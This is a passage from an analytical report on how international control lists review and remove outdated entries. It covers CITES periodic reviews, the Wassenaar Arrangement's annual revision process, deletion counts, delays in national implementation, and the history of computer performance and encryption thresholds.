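| Caribbean monk seal | 2011 | 2014 and 2024 | 2025 | 14 |

Governments acted on the finding that the Mexican plant *Tillandsia mauryana* had no international trade in wild specimens, but only eleven years after the plant was selected for review. The reviews of the three species in the 2022 row went more smoothly. Mexico and the United States wrote them, the Animals Committee supported them in 2021, and the conference adopted all three downgrades by consensus the next year.

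In every row except the last, the vote came within two years of the review or recommendation. The cases differ in how long the species waited before that for somebody to do the review. More frequent conferences would therefore have saved a year or two at most for the puma or *Tillandsia mauryana*, while a deadline and a paid reviewer could have saved much more.

### The 2025 conference

The conference deleted both the monk seal and the bontebok, although the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's overview named only the bontebok. The bontebok's deletion almost certainly didn't come from the Periodic Review, because it is not among the animals selected between 2004 and 2022. The committees could have selected it in July 2024, but that would have left less than a year to review it before governments had to submit their proposals.

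The Guadalupe fur seal's downgrade did follow a periodic review. The committee selected the species in 2017, the United States and Mexico volunteered to review it, and Mexico submitted the review seven years later.

Parlatore's podocarp, the conifer that governments downgraded at the same conference, was in the first group of plants reviewed. That earlier review concluded that its Appendix I listing was appropriate. Its circumstances may have changed since then, or governments may have judged the same facts differently.

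The Periodic Review therefore accounts for one of these two deletions and one of the two downgrades. Governments added 77 species at the same conference, more than the 43 deletions in the whole tally, which includes the 20 plants deleted without a completed review. The 77 additions also exceed the 63 animal reviews recorded as complete over about two decades, so reviewing capacity lags far behind the growth of the list.

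## The Wassenaar Arrangement's annual review

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change their control lists every December, so in principle they could delete an entry within a year of noticing it is obsolete. By comparison, a CITES review cycle takes four to six years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014), the US agency that controls dual-use exports, wrote that members had revised the lists every year since 1996. The annual revisions continued until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

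The experts mostly work on proposals that governments file, so the annual revision doesn't necessarily cover every entry. Governments have removed whole groups of old entries through these proposals. Since 2022 they have agreed on few changes of any kind, and some have started to add controls outside the Arrangement.

### From proposal to plenary

The idea for a change may come from a licensing officer who sees companies misreading an entry, a defence ministry worried about a new technology, or a company whose foreign competitors can sell the same product without a licence. Only a government can submit a proposal. Evans describes the form, which has thirteen sections. Four give the submitting country, the proposal's title, and the current and proposed texts. Two explain the background and the technical justification. Another four address whether the item is a major or key element of military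 capability, whether non-members can supply it, whether governments can control it, and whether another regime already does. The other three are for consequential changes to other entries, a proposed review date and any other information.

Governments upload their proposals to a secure system in early March. The Secretariat then compiles the earlier changes to the same part of the list, with the reasons members gave at the time. This record helps with old entries, because the people who wrote them have probably moved to other jobs.

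The proposals go to the Experts Group. Evans gives two versions of its calendar. In one, the group meets formally in March or April and again in September, with an informal session in June or July. In the other, it first meets in June and again in the autumn. The Arrangement's recent public statements don't show which is correct, because they give dates only for the plenary, the annual meeting that takes the final decisions. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) gives 4 and 5 December, and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) gives 3 and 4 December. In either version, experts have roughly six months between receiving a proposal and their last formal session of the year.

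The sessions usually last two weeks. At the first one, the experts agree on some proposals quickly and set up technical working groups for the harder ones. Other governments can offer counter-proposals, and at the end the group polls every member on every proposal. Over the summer, governments informally negotiate the wording and the numbers. If they agree in the autumn, the text goes to the plenary; otherwise, they decide whether to drop the proposal or carry it over to the next year. Under an unwritten rule, a sponsor must withdraw and reformulate a proposal that has not been agreed after three years.

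What a government can do in this process depends heavily on its staff. The United States, Britain and Russia typically send ten or more delegates to the Experts Group. Canada and Sweden send one or two, and Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely send any. Company specialists can attend only as part of a national delegation, usually just for the discussion of their own technology. An obsolete entry that matters mainly to exporters in a small member state may therefore have nobody to argue for removing it.

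The plenary has two days to approve the list changes, the budget and all other business, and most delegates were not involved in the technical negotiations. The experts try to settle political disputes beforehand, so that no government has to explain at the plenary why it is refusing a change. As a result, most proposals that fail do so out of public view. The working groups' reports are also restricted to members.

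Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot calculate what share of proposed deletions members adopt. But the number of proposals gives an upper limit on how much of the list members examine. Evans put the number at about 60 in an average year, far more than any other export-control regime handles. If each of the 60 dealt with a different dual-use entry, they would cover about 6% of a list with more than 1,000 items. The real share must be lower, since some proposals concern munitions and others would add new entries.

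### Grounds for deletion

Four of the form's questions come from the Arrangement's official selection criteria for dual-use goods. The main criterion is whether the item is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. A fifth criterion is whether anyone can write a clear and objective specification of the item.

A government that wants a new or wider control usually cites the military danger. In a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, for example, the sponsor wrote that the lasers were small, light and efficient enough to make a portable weapon for dazzling soldiers, and that it would be hazardous to the naked eye at hundreds of metres or more. Governments seeking to loosen a control usually argue that the current text fails one of the criteria.

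In principle, showing that an item fails a single criterion can be enough to justify deleting it. But no rule requires members to delete an entry that fails, and one member's objection is enough to keep it.

The "proposed review date" on the form could help, because the sponsor can use it to say when members should look at the entry again. On the lists themselves, the only sign of such a date is the Validity Note, an expiry clause that members attach to a few entries. Members don't always let these entries lapse. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2012) records that they extended the note on one information-security entry to 2015. In 2014 they attached notes to two new controls, one on electronic equipment and one on manufacturing equipment for engines, and deleted two older notes. One of the deleted notes belonged to a munitions entry that does not appear among that year's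 deletions, so a temporary control had apparently become permanent. Members still use Validity Notes, and the *Summary of Changes* (2021) includes a new three-year one.

### Whether anyone checks the whole list

For most of its history, the Wassenaar Arrangement seems to have had no routine for working through the entries on its control lists in order. Evans, writing in 2014, did not describe one.

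This may have changed. According to the 2024 plenary statement, members "continued a comprehensive and systematic review" of the lists that year to make sure they remained relevant, and the 2025 statement repeats the phrase for both the Munitions List and the dual-use list. Neither statement gives a start date, a deadline, an order of work or the number of entries checked so far. The review therefore covers the whole list, but it is not clearly scheduled, since nothing public commits members to finishing it or starting another.

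There is indirect evidence of an earlier sweep through the list. The *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2023*, the EU's line-by-line account of how it copied regime decisions into its own control list, covers the Wassenaar decisions of December 2022. It has about 150 lines marked as Wassenaar changes, across all nine categories of dual-use goods. Roughly nine in ten are editorial, and most of these concern technical notes. Somebody evidently went through the entire list to make its notes consistent. That doesn't require judging whether each item still matters militarily, and the same decisions removed only one entry.

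Checking every entry properly would take a lot of time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's review of both its lists, which ended in 2013, took nine official sessions of about a week each, plus informal meetings. Wassenaar's experts already spend up to six weeks a year on the proposals they receive. They could fit in a full review only by meeting more often or by spreading it over several years, and they may now be doing the latter.

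### The 2014 vessel deletions

The clearest case of the annual review removing old entries came in December 2014, when members deleted nine paragraphs on unconventional ships. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015) lists four deletions from the entry for vessels and five from the entry for marine systems and components. The deleted paragraphs covered three kinds of craft and their parts: surface-effect vehicles, which ride on a cushion of air; hydrofoils, which rise out of the water on submerged wings; and small-waterplane-area vessels, whose slim hulls at the waterline keep them steady in waves.

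In the same decision, members created a new entry for the technology behind these three kinds of vessel. In export control, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A shipyard no longer needed a licence under these paragraphs to export a hydrofoil, but it might still need one to export the knowledge of how to build it. Governments had apparently concluded that some of the engineering still needed control after the ships were removed from the list.

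Members did the same with aircraft engines in December 2022, when they deleted one paragraph of the engine entry and added an entry for technology that makes supersonic flight possible. A deletion at Wassenaar can therefore mean that members have moved control from a product to the know-how behind it. This is often sensible and makes the list more accurate, but counting deleted paragraphs will overstate how much members have freed from control.

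The official summary doesn't give reasons for the vessel deletions or name the government that proposed them. Members made no changes to the marine category in 2012. If the unwritten three-year limit held, a government filed the successful version of the proposal between 2012 and 2014. The United States put the 2014 plenary's decisions into law on 21 May 2015, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). On that timeline, the process would have taken between 14 and 38 months from filing to US law.

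That is quick for an international control list. But it doesn't show how long the nine paragraphs had been obsolete before anybody filed a proposal, which is the delay a scheduled review should shorten. The nine related paragraphs were removed together, which suggests that nobody had been removing them one at a time as each type of ship lost its military interest.

### Counting the changes

To see whether 2014 was typical, it helps to count the changes for several years under one rule. The table below covers numbered and lettered paragraphs in the nine categories of the dual-use list:

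- A paragraph counts as added or deleted only if the official summary reports this as a change in its own right. Sub-paragraphs that appear or disappear while members rewrite an entry don't count.
- A paragraph counts as narrowed or widened if a new threshold or term clearly puts fewer or more products under control.
- Notes, definitions and the Munitions List don't count. Neither do the two lists of especially sensitive items, because they repeat entries from the main list.

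The figures for 2014 and 2018 come from the Arrangement's summaries, including its *Summary of Changes* (2018). Those for 2022 to 2024 come from the EU's equivalents, which leave out the Munitions List. The *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2024*, which covers the 2023 decisions, marks each change with the regime it came from. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which covers the 2024 decisions, does not, so the table leaves out entries whose numbers show they came from outside the Arrangement.

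| Plenary | Added | Deleted | Narrowed | Widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| 2018 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the remaining changes are edits or rewrites whose effect on the scope of control isn't clear from the summaries. One change in 2018 only added a hyphen to the name of an explosive. The EU summary of the 2023 decisions has about 70 Wassenaar lines, and many of them only replace "better" with "less (better)" or move a definition.

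The table shows almost no widened entries, partly because of how it counts changes. When governments want to control more, they tend to add a paragraph, which the table counts as an addition rather than a widening. The one clear exception is the 2023 decision to extend the entry on equipment for growing semiconductor crystals to gallium oxide.

Narrowing is the more interesting category for a study of obsolete entries, because it lets members release outdated products while keeping the entry. In 2014 they raised the thresholds for several kinds of electronics and computing technology, and they tightened the definition of controlled chip-making equipment from a resolution of 95 nanometres to 45. Older and cruder machines dropped out of control and the paragraph stayed in place. An entry that members adjust like this every few years may never become obsolete, and a count of deletions would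 miss the work completely. (Computer and encryption entries have their own history of such adjustments.)

The number of deletions can mislead in other ways. More than half of the 16 in 2014 were the vessel paragraphs. One of the three in 2018 was a paragraph on submersible vehicles, but members also completely rewrote the neighbouring paragraph and removed the word "tethered" from the neighbouring paragraph's entry on the list of sensitive items, so they were probably merging two controls into one. In 2022 they seem to have done the reverse, moving material from an existing paragraph into a new one nearby on electric propulsion motors.

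Members sometimes remove a control in stages. In 2022 they changed one parameter for submersible vehicles from an "optical" data link to a "wireless optical" one. Two years later they deleted the parameter. The table shows neither step because neither added or removed a whole entry.

Even in the best year, only a small share of the list was deleted. Sixteen deletions are about 1.6% of a 1,000-item list, and three are 0.3%. These figures are rough because an item can contain many paragraphs, but they make it plausible that an obsolete entry could stay for decades if nobody pushes for its removal.

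The table omits the 2025 plenary because the chair's statement describes groups of items, not individual paragraphs. Members removed the entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, "which are now deemed to have no military significance". This is the clearest official finding of obsolescence in any of these documents. Members also updated or clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The statement mentions no new controls, but it lists only highlights and may leave some out.

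### After Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia, a founding member of the Arrangement, kept its seat after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Under the consensus rule, it can veto any change that the United States, Japan or the European members want. Russia's arms industry could use many of the goods they most want to control.

In explaining its 2025 update, the European Commission blamed the slowdown on Russia, whose behaviour it said had restricted the number of changes agreed in 2024 (reposted by KPMG, 2025). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in its 2024 yearbook that all four multilateral export-control regimes had adopted "at least limited updates" to their lists in 2023. The University of Liège (2025), whose researchers follow European export controls, reports that members of the regimes could not agree unanimously on some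 technological risks.

Despite the blockage, members agreed after the invasion to control supersonic technology, iodine pentafluoride and a method of making metal powders with ultrasound. The 2024 plenary also added controls on sub-orbital spacecraft to the Munitions List.

It is harder to tell whether Russia also blocked removals. Members deleted three dual-use paragraphs in the three plenaries from 2022 to 2024, compared with 19 in the two earlier years in the table, or ten excluding the vessels. Additions fell from 15 to four. The sharp fall in both doesn't fit well with Russia vetoing new controls while accepting every deletion.

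No public record shows who objected to what, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Russia would seem to gain from shorter lists. But Western governments had a new reason to keep any entry that might make it harder for Russia to buy equipment, even one they would otherwise have dropped. Governments may also have been less willing to trade deletions for new controls. Evans reported well before the invasion that several states had at some point vetoed every change in a given year to make a wider political point, so a freeze on both additions and deletions would have precedents.

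Two earlier years are also a weak baseline, especially when one includes an unusually large removal of entries. Activity was already much lower in 2018 than in 2014. Political conflict does not always stop the work either, since the 2014 plenary agreed on its long list of changes only nine months after Russia annexed Crimea.

The 2025 removals are the best evidence that members can still delete entries, at least uncontroversial ones. All 42 members, including Russia, the United States and Ukraine, accepted that the temperature sensors and underwater equipment had no military significance. Since 2022, members have not deleted an entry for anything that one side in the war clearly wanted and the other wanted to deny it.

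The members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. In late November, the lists from December 2025 were still current, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*.

### Controls outside the Arrangement

Governments that could not get a new control through the plenary began to adopt it themselves. The EU's 2025 update was the first to include items that the regimes had not agreed on, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. These items are numbered in a new 500 series. The EU summary lists 23 entries in it, including quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems, additive manufacturing machines and several kinds of chip-making equipment. The EU adopted one new dual-use paragraph from the Wassenaar plenary of the previous December.

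The controls are only partly European in origin. The European Commission, in a report on its use of the power to amend the list, describes them as commitments that member states made, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to control additional items uniformly. In other words, a group of like-minded members coordinated outside the consensus procedure, and then each changed its own law.

The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the Commission's September 2026 update again added commitments by member states to the regimes' decisions, in this case those from 2025. The new items included equipment for inspecting the masks used in advanced chip-making, machines for cleaning single wafers, and some advanced computing chips.

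Britain also has its own national controls, including PL9013, which covers high-end processors among other things. In *NTE 2025/06 upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025), the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing authority, announced new technical parameters for the chips "most suitable for AI training".

Moving controls outside the Arrangement lets governments add items despite a single member's veto, but the Experts Group cannot later delete entries that aren't on the Wassenaar list. Each government has to notice that a quantum computer or chip-making machine on its national list has become ordinary, then remove the control alone or persuade its partners to act together. A company in one country could remain under a control that its competitors' governments have already dropped.

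The EU schedules a review of the Commission's power to amend the list by this procedure, but not of the entries themselves. The power runs for five years from September 2021, and the Commission had to report on it at least nine months before the end of that term. The Commission used the power seven times up to early December 2025. Entries added this way can stay on the list indefinitely.

### From the plenary to national law

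A decision in Vienna doesn't bind exporters until their government changes its own rules. Members should do this "as soon as possible", as the Bureau of Industry and Security put it in 2014, partly so that companies in different countries compete on equal terms. Evans found that the change takes effect immediately in countries that use the Wassenaar lists directly, but can take almost a year in those that must translate it into another language or list structure.

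The time that the larger jurisdictions actually took varies a good deal:

| Plenary | Jurisdiction | Date of the new rule | Months after the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | United States | 4 August 2014 | 8 |
| December 2014 | United States | 21 May 2015 | 5½ |
| December 2021, four technologies | United States | 15 August 2022 | 8 |
| December 2021, remaining changes | United States | 24 February 2023 | 14 |
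| December 2022 | United States | 18 October 2023 | 10½ |
| December 2024, at least in part | United Kingdom | 20 May 2025 | 5½ |
| December 2024 | European Union | 15 November 2025 | 11 |
| December 2025 | European Union | 19 November 2026 | 11½ |

The US figures for the two latest plenaries in the table come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) and its *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The British date comes from the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/13 the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The British update's new definitions of satellites and space probes also appear in the EU's account of its 2025 changes. The date for the latest EU update is its publication date, as given in *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs software company AEB.

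The United States implemented the changes agreed in December 2021 through two rules. The first, in August 2022, added four technologies that met the American legal test for "emerging or foundational" technologies. The other changes had to wait another six months. It is understandable for officials who are short of time to deal with new dangers first, but if they do so regularly, exporters will wait longer for an obsolete control to be removed than for a new one to be added.

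The EU's latest update came out about two weeks before the month of the next plenary, so EU exporters spent nearly the whole year working from a list that the Arrangement's members had already replaced. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) notes that the Arrangement published its new lists on 5 December 2025, one day after the plenary ended. EU companies still needed a licence until late the following November to export the temperature sensors that all 42 governments had just found to have no military significance.

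The delay may be even longer in countries outside the Arrangement. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who heads the Wassenaar Secretariat, told a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty that the lists were a "global standard" and that the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Countries that copy the lists have no duty to copy each year's deletions, and the Secretariat has no authority to require them to.

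The decision lag for a Wassenaar entry is the sum of these stages. A proposal takes about nine months from early March to the December plenary, then another five and a half to fourteen months to enter the law of one of these jurisdictions. A deletion that succeeds at the first attempt therefore takes 14 to 23 months, and one that uses its full three years takes 38 to 47. Evans estimated the lag in the 1990s at about two years, during which the performance of a typical computer roughly doubled.

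## Computer and encryption limits on the Wassenaar list

A lag of a year or two does the most damage when an entry is defined by a number that technology keeps overtaking. The Wassenaar entry for digital computers, numbered 4A003, is a well-documented example. Since the 1990s members have repeatedly raised the speed above which it applies, and they once replaced the formula for measuring speed, but the entry remains. By contrast, they adopted a limit on mass-market encryption in 1998 for a two-year term and deleted it in 2000.

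### How the entry measures a computer

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers*, a category of its list of 3 December 1998, controlled digital computers with a "composite theoretical performance" above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated this figure in three steps:

1. Find the rate R at which each processor performs basic arithmetic, in millions of operations per second.
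2. Multiply R by an adjustment for word length, L = 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the number of bits in the numbers it handles. L is 1 for 64-bit arithmetic and 2/3 for 32-bit.
3. Add the processors together. If they share memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others at 75%.

In a machine whose 64-bit processors share memory and each perform 500 million operations per second, the first processor adds 500 MTOPS and each additional one adds 375. A machine with five processors totals exactly 2,000 MTOPS, so it is not controlled. A sixth processor raises the total to 2,375, and the exporter needs a licence.

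The formula had two weaknesses that grew worse with time. Exporters were not supposed to add up the ratings of computers linked by an ordinary local network, so twenty machines of 1,900 MTOPS each counted as twenty uncontrolled computers, however well they worked together. The formula also scored operations on short numbers generously. A chip that could perform four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation scored twice as high for the four as for the one, and by the early 2000s cheap processors routinely worked this way to handle sound and video.

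In December 2005 members switched to "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The new formula counts only additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The US rule that adopted the change, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006), calls the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how the two types compare in use. The first limit was 0.75 WT, which a computer with non-vector processors reached at a peak of 2.5 teraflops and a vector machine at about 0.83.

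### The limits since 1996

The United States copied the Wassenaar entry into its own rules, but an exception let exporters ship much faster machines without a licence. For "tier 3" countries, which included China, India and Russia, the exception had its own limit, which in practice mattered more to American companies than the Wassenaar limit. The table gives both limits. Most of the US figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress.

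| Date set | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | US, civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| December 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | Wassenaar list |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | US, civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | US, civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | US, all buyers in tier 3 |
| Before December 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | US copy of the Wassenaar entry |
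| 1 December 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Wassenaar list |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | US, tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | US, tier 3 |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar list, and US tier 3 from 2006 |
| By 2023 | 70 WT | Hong Kong's copy of the Wassenaar entry |

The original Wassenaar limit of 1996 was probably also 2,000 MTOPS. The United States had used that figure as its general limit since January 1996, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1999), which brought US rules into line with the latest Wassenaar changes, mentions no new one. (The bureau later became the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

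The tier 3 limit rose much faster than the performance of ordinary computers. The Federal Register puts an Intel 386, a chip that went on sale in 1985, at about 6 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ranged from 6,000 to 12,000. On average, performance doubled in a little under two years, which is close to Evans's estimate for the 1990s. The tier 3 limit went from 7,000 to 190,000 in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Part of the difference is that officials based the 190,000 figure on a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, not on a desktop computer.

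The lower limits fell behind desktop computers. In January 1996 the US government expected computers of 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, so the Wassenaar limit of 2,000 was probably out of date when members reissued it in December 1998. By January 2002 a single Itanium chip matched the next limit, 6,500. Members had agreed in December 2000 to raise that limit to 28,000, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) put the change into effect in the US only on 5 March 2002, fifteen months later. Few exporters probably suffered much from the delay, because the exception already let them ship computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS to tier 3.

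The tier 3 limit changed at very uneven intervals. The first limit in the table lasted three and a half years, the next three together lasted about eighteen months, and the 190,000 limit lasted four years. A review every two years, for example, would have been too infrequent for 2000 and unnecessary for 2003.

The limit has changed more slowly since 2005. It has risen 93-fold to 70 WT, with an intermediate step at 29 WT, and has doubled roughly every 2.7 years if the last rise is dated to Hong Kong's 2023 amendment. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department lists amendments to the paragraph in 2006, 2010, 2013, 2015, 2021 and 2023. If all of them changed the number, the average limit lasted 3.4 years. Reaching 70 WT no longer takes an enormous machine. The LX2, a supercomputer processor described in June 2026, peaks at 60.3 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so between two and four of them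 would exceed the limit, depending on the weight applied.

Members set the 2005 limit for software and technology used to develop and produce computers at 0.04 WT because manufacturers projected that a 0.0384 WT chip would be in production by the end of 2007. This allowed for about two years of progress before the limit began to cover ordinary products. By December 2014 members had raised the limit to 1.0 WT, 25 times the original, again doubling about every two years.

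### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined these decisions repeatedly. Its reports are the best public evidence of how officials chose the limits, and they are mostly critical.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system was ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled machines together. A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. By this measure, the limit of 28,000 MTOPS was out of date more than a year before the President announced it. Clusters were harder to run than to build, though, and a single fast machine was still worth more to a buyer than a cluster with the same MTOPS.

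Two years later the auditors found the opposite mistake. Officials had justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that ten named companies would soon be selling 32-chip Itanium servers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one was making them when GAO staff contacted the companies that year. The prediction came from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not checked it with a formal study of foreign supply. The other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000, because the United States had raised its own without their agreement.

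GAO's more basic complaint was that officials considered which computers were on sale but hardly considered what those computers could do. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. A 2001 report from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapon designers, and by 2004 some desktops exceeded that level. The machines still posed a danger but had become too common to control, and the Wassenaar criteria include no rule for which of these two facts should decide whether they stay on the list.

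The change of formula drew similar criticism. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), officials could not show how they had arrived at 0.75 WT. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that computers last three to six years and that many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer that has become less useful to the US government may still have military uses for someone else.

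The auditors judged the decisions by the tests in an American statute, which are stricter than anything Wassenaar requires. The Defense Department called an exhaustive list of military uses impractical, which was reasonable because the list would need rewriting with every new chip. But the audits show that frequent updates to a numerical limit can be careless.

### Advance notice to Congress

The statute, a 1997 defence law, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and any of four departments could then insist on a licence. The President could raise that figure, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

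In August 2000 the President raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but the change to the advance-notice figure could not take effect until February 2001. On 10 January 2001, before that waiting period ended, a new limit of 85,000 MTOPS was announced.

Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, and after that the wait added little delay. The 190,000 limit took effect two months after its announcement. The 2006 update took four and a half months from the Wassenaar plenary to the US rule, faster than any of the US updates between 2014 and 2023 described earlier. The report went to Congress on 3 February and the rule took effect on 24 April. The process was slower in the next decade. Members agreed another rise in December 2015, but the report did not reach Congress until June 2016, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary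 Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) took effect only that September. The same rule contained that plenary's changes to dozens of other entries, so a notice requirement for one entry may have held up the rest.

The law did more to prevent deletion than to delay updates. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls altogether because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the statute required him to keep them. He advised the incoming administration to seek the statute's repeal. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

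It may also have kept a bad formula in place. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded at the end of 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export control. In 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing or eliminating the measure needed a change in the law. Yet in 2006 the administration replaced it after sending Congress the usual kind of report, so the legal obstacle was perhaps smaller than Commerce had suggested. A review of the controls was under way in 2002, but Defense officials told GAO it had no deadline and no formal terms of reference. Wassenaar members received a US proposal in April 2005 and agreed to it that December, so the international procedure took eight months of the ten years between the study and the new formula.

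### Updating a number and deleting an entry

The American statute cannot explain why the other members also kept the entry. They publish no reasons, but the US record suggests one. In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments identified a class of expensive, specially ordered machines that mattered for national security and that governments could still control. Raising the limit releases desktops and common servers but keeps this class on the list, whereas deleting the entry would release everything. As long as the fastest computers are both dangerous and scarce, the entry is not obsolete, and an outdated limit should be raised.

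The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued in 2001 that neither MTOPS nor any other parameter measured modern systems properly, and that governments should drop the controls. Defenders of the limit answered that an imperfect measure was better than none. Members later found a better formula, which weakens the center's argument a little, but no formula solved the problem of clusters. In 2014 members stopped requiring exporters to add up the performance of some linked processors that did not share memory, which narrowed the control to machines the formula could measure.

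Members did delete neighbouring controls when the whole class of product had spread or lost its purpose. In 2002 they stopped controlling general-purpose microprocessors, the chips inside phones and personal computers, but kept the limit on complete machines. In 2014 they deleted an entry for software that supported controlled computer technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the software was no longer in use and not a security concern. At the same plenary, members raised the limit for computer development software from 0.60 to 1.0 WT. Raising a limit would not have made the deleted entry useful, because there was nothing left for it to control.

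At the 2015 plenary, Wassenaar members deleted entries for three more reasons. They removed certain fluorinated seals and gaskets because testing disproved the belief that fluorine made them resist heat and chemicals. They removed some hydraulic fluids because users had abandoned them or were phasing them out. They also removed a type of plasma etching machine for making chips because of its foreign availability. The Bureau had already found equivalent machines on sale in China and had relaxed its own licensing in May 2015. Wassenaar agreed to the deletion seven months later, and it took effect in US law in September 2016, about sixteen months after the Bureau's finding.

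An entry with an adjustable number, like the AI rules that use training computation, therefore depends on someone continuing to update the number. The United States had a separate national entry for computers, imposed for anti-terrorism reasons, with a limit of 6 MTOPS. That limit was still in place in 2006, two decades after the 386 processor came out. When officials changed the formula, they simply converted the limit to 0.00001 WT. They may have wanted to cover almost every computer, but a limit that low no longer distinguishes between machines.

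### The two-year limit on encryption

Encryption scrambles data with a key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Information Security*, another category of the December 1998 list, controlled products using symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks the data, with keys longer than 56 bits. A "Cryptography Note" exempted products on general sale to the public, provided that:

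- buyers could not easily change the encryption;
- buyers could install the product without much help from the supplier;
- the exporter would give the authorities details on request;
- the key was no longer than 64 bits.

This tightened the controls on software. Mass-market programs of all kinds had previously been exempt, but Taylor (1998), in *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries*, reported that an Australian official had confirmed the exemption no longer applied to encryption. In return, the new limit was temporary. Taylor reported that it would last two years, "after which it will be reviewed". According to another account from the same month, the control would run for two years and could be renewed only by unanimous consent.

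The first version describes a scheduled review, under which a lone objector could have kept the limit in place. The second describes an expiry clause, under which a lone objector could have ended it. The converted copy of the December 1998 list that survives online has the 64-bit limit but no time limit, so it doesn't settle which version is right. Koops gives better evidence in *Crypto Law Survey*, recording that the limit had a Validity Note, Wassenaar's form of expiry clause. The second version is therefore more likely.

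Members met on 30 November and 1 December 2000, two days before the second anniversary of the list. It was the last plenary before the 64-bit limit was due to lapse, and they voted to delete both the limit and its Validity Note. Mass-market products became exempt whatever the length of their keys.

American exporters had to wait longer, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) did not publish the matching US rule until 6 June 2002, eighteen months after the plenary. That rule made mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits eligible for the easier treatment "for the first time". The expiry date on the Wassenaar list did not make national rules expire, and this deletion took about as long to reach US law as the new computer limit agreed at the same meeting.

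That meeting is also the main reason to be cautious about crediting the expiry clause. On the same day, members raised the computer limit more than fourfold, and no deadline is known to have forced them. The United States had relaxed its encryption rules six weeks earlier to match the European Union, which was easing exports among its 15 members and to eight other countries. Members might therefore have dropped the 64-bit limit in 2000 even without the clause. The clause did force them to address the limit by a known date, and it probably meant that no single member could have kept the limit in place.

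The 56-bit limit next to it had no known expiry date, and Bureau of Industry and Security guidance still uses it, although modern encryption normally has keys of 128 bits or more. The missing expiry date may not explain why it survived. Once mass-market products were exempt, far fewer companies had a reason to oppose the lower limit, and governments may still want to monitor exports of specialised encryption. A Validity Note also does not guarantee removal, since members have extended at least one. The 1998 limit is one example of an expiry clause working under a consensus rule, at a time when the most influential governments had already changed their minds.

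## Reviews required by United States law: dangerous pathogens and endangered species

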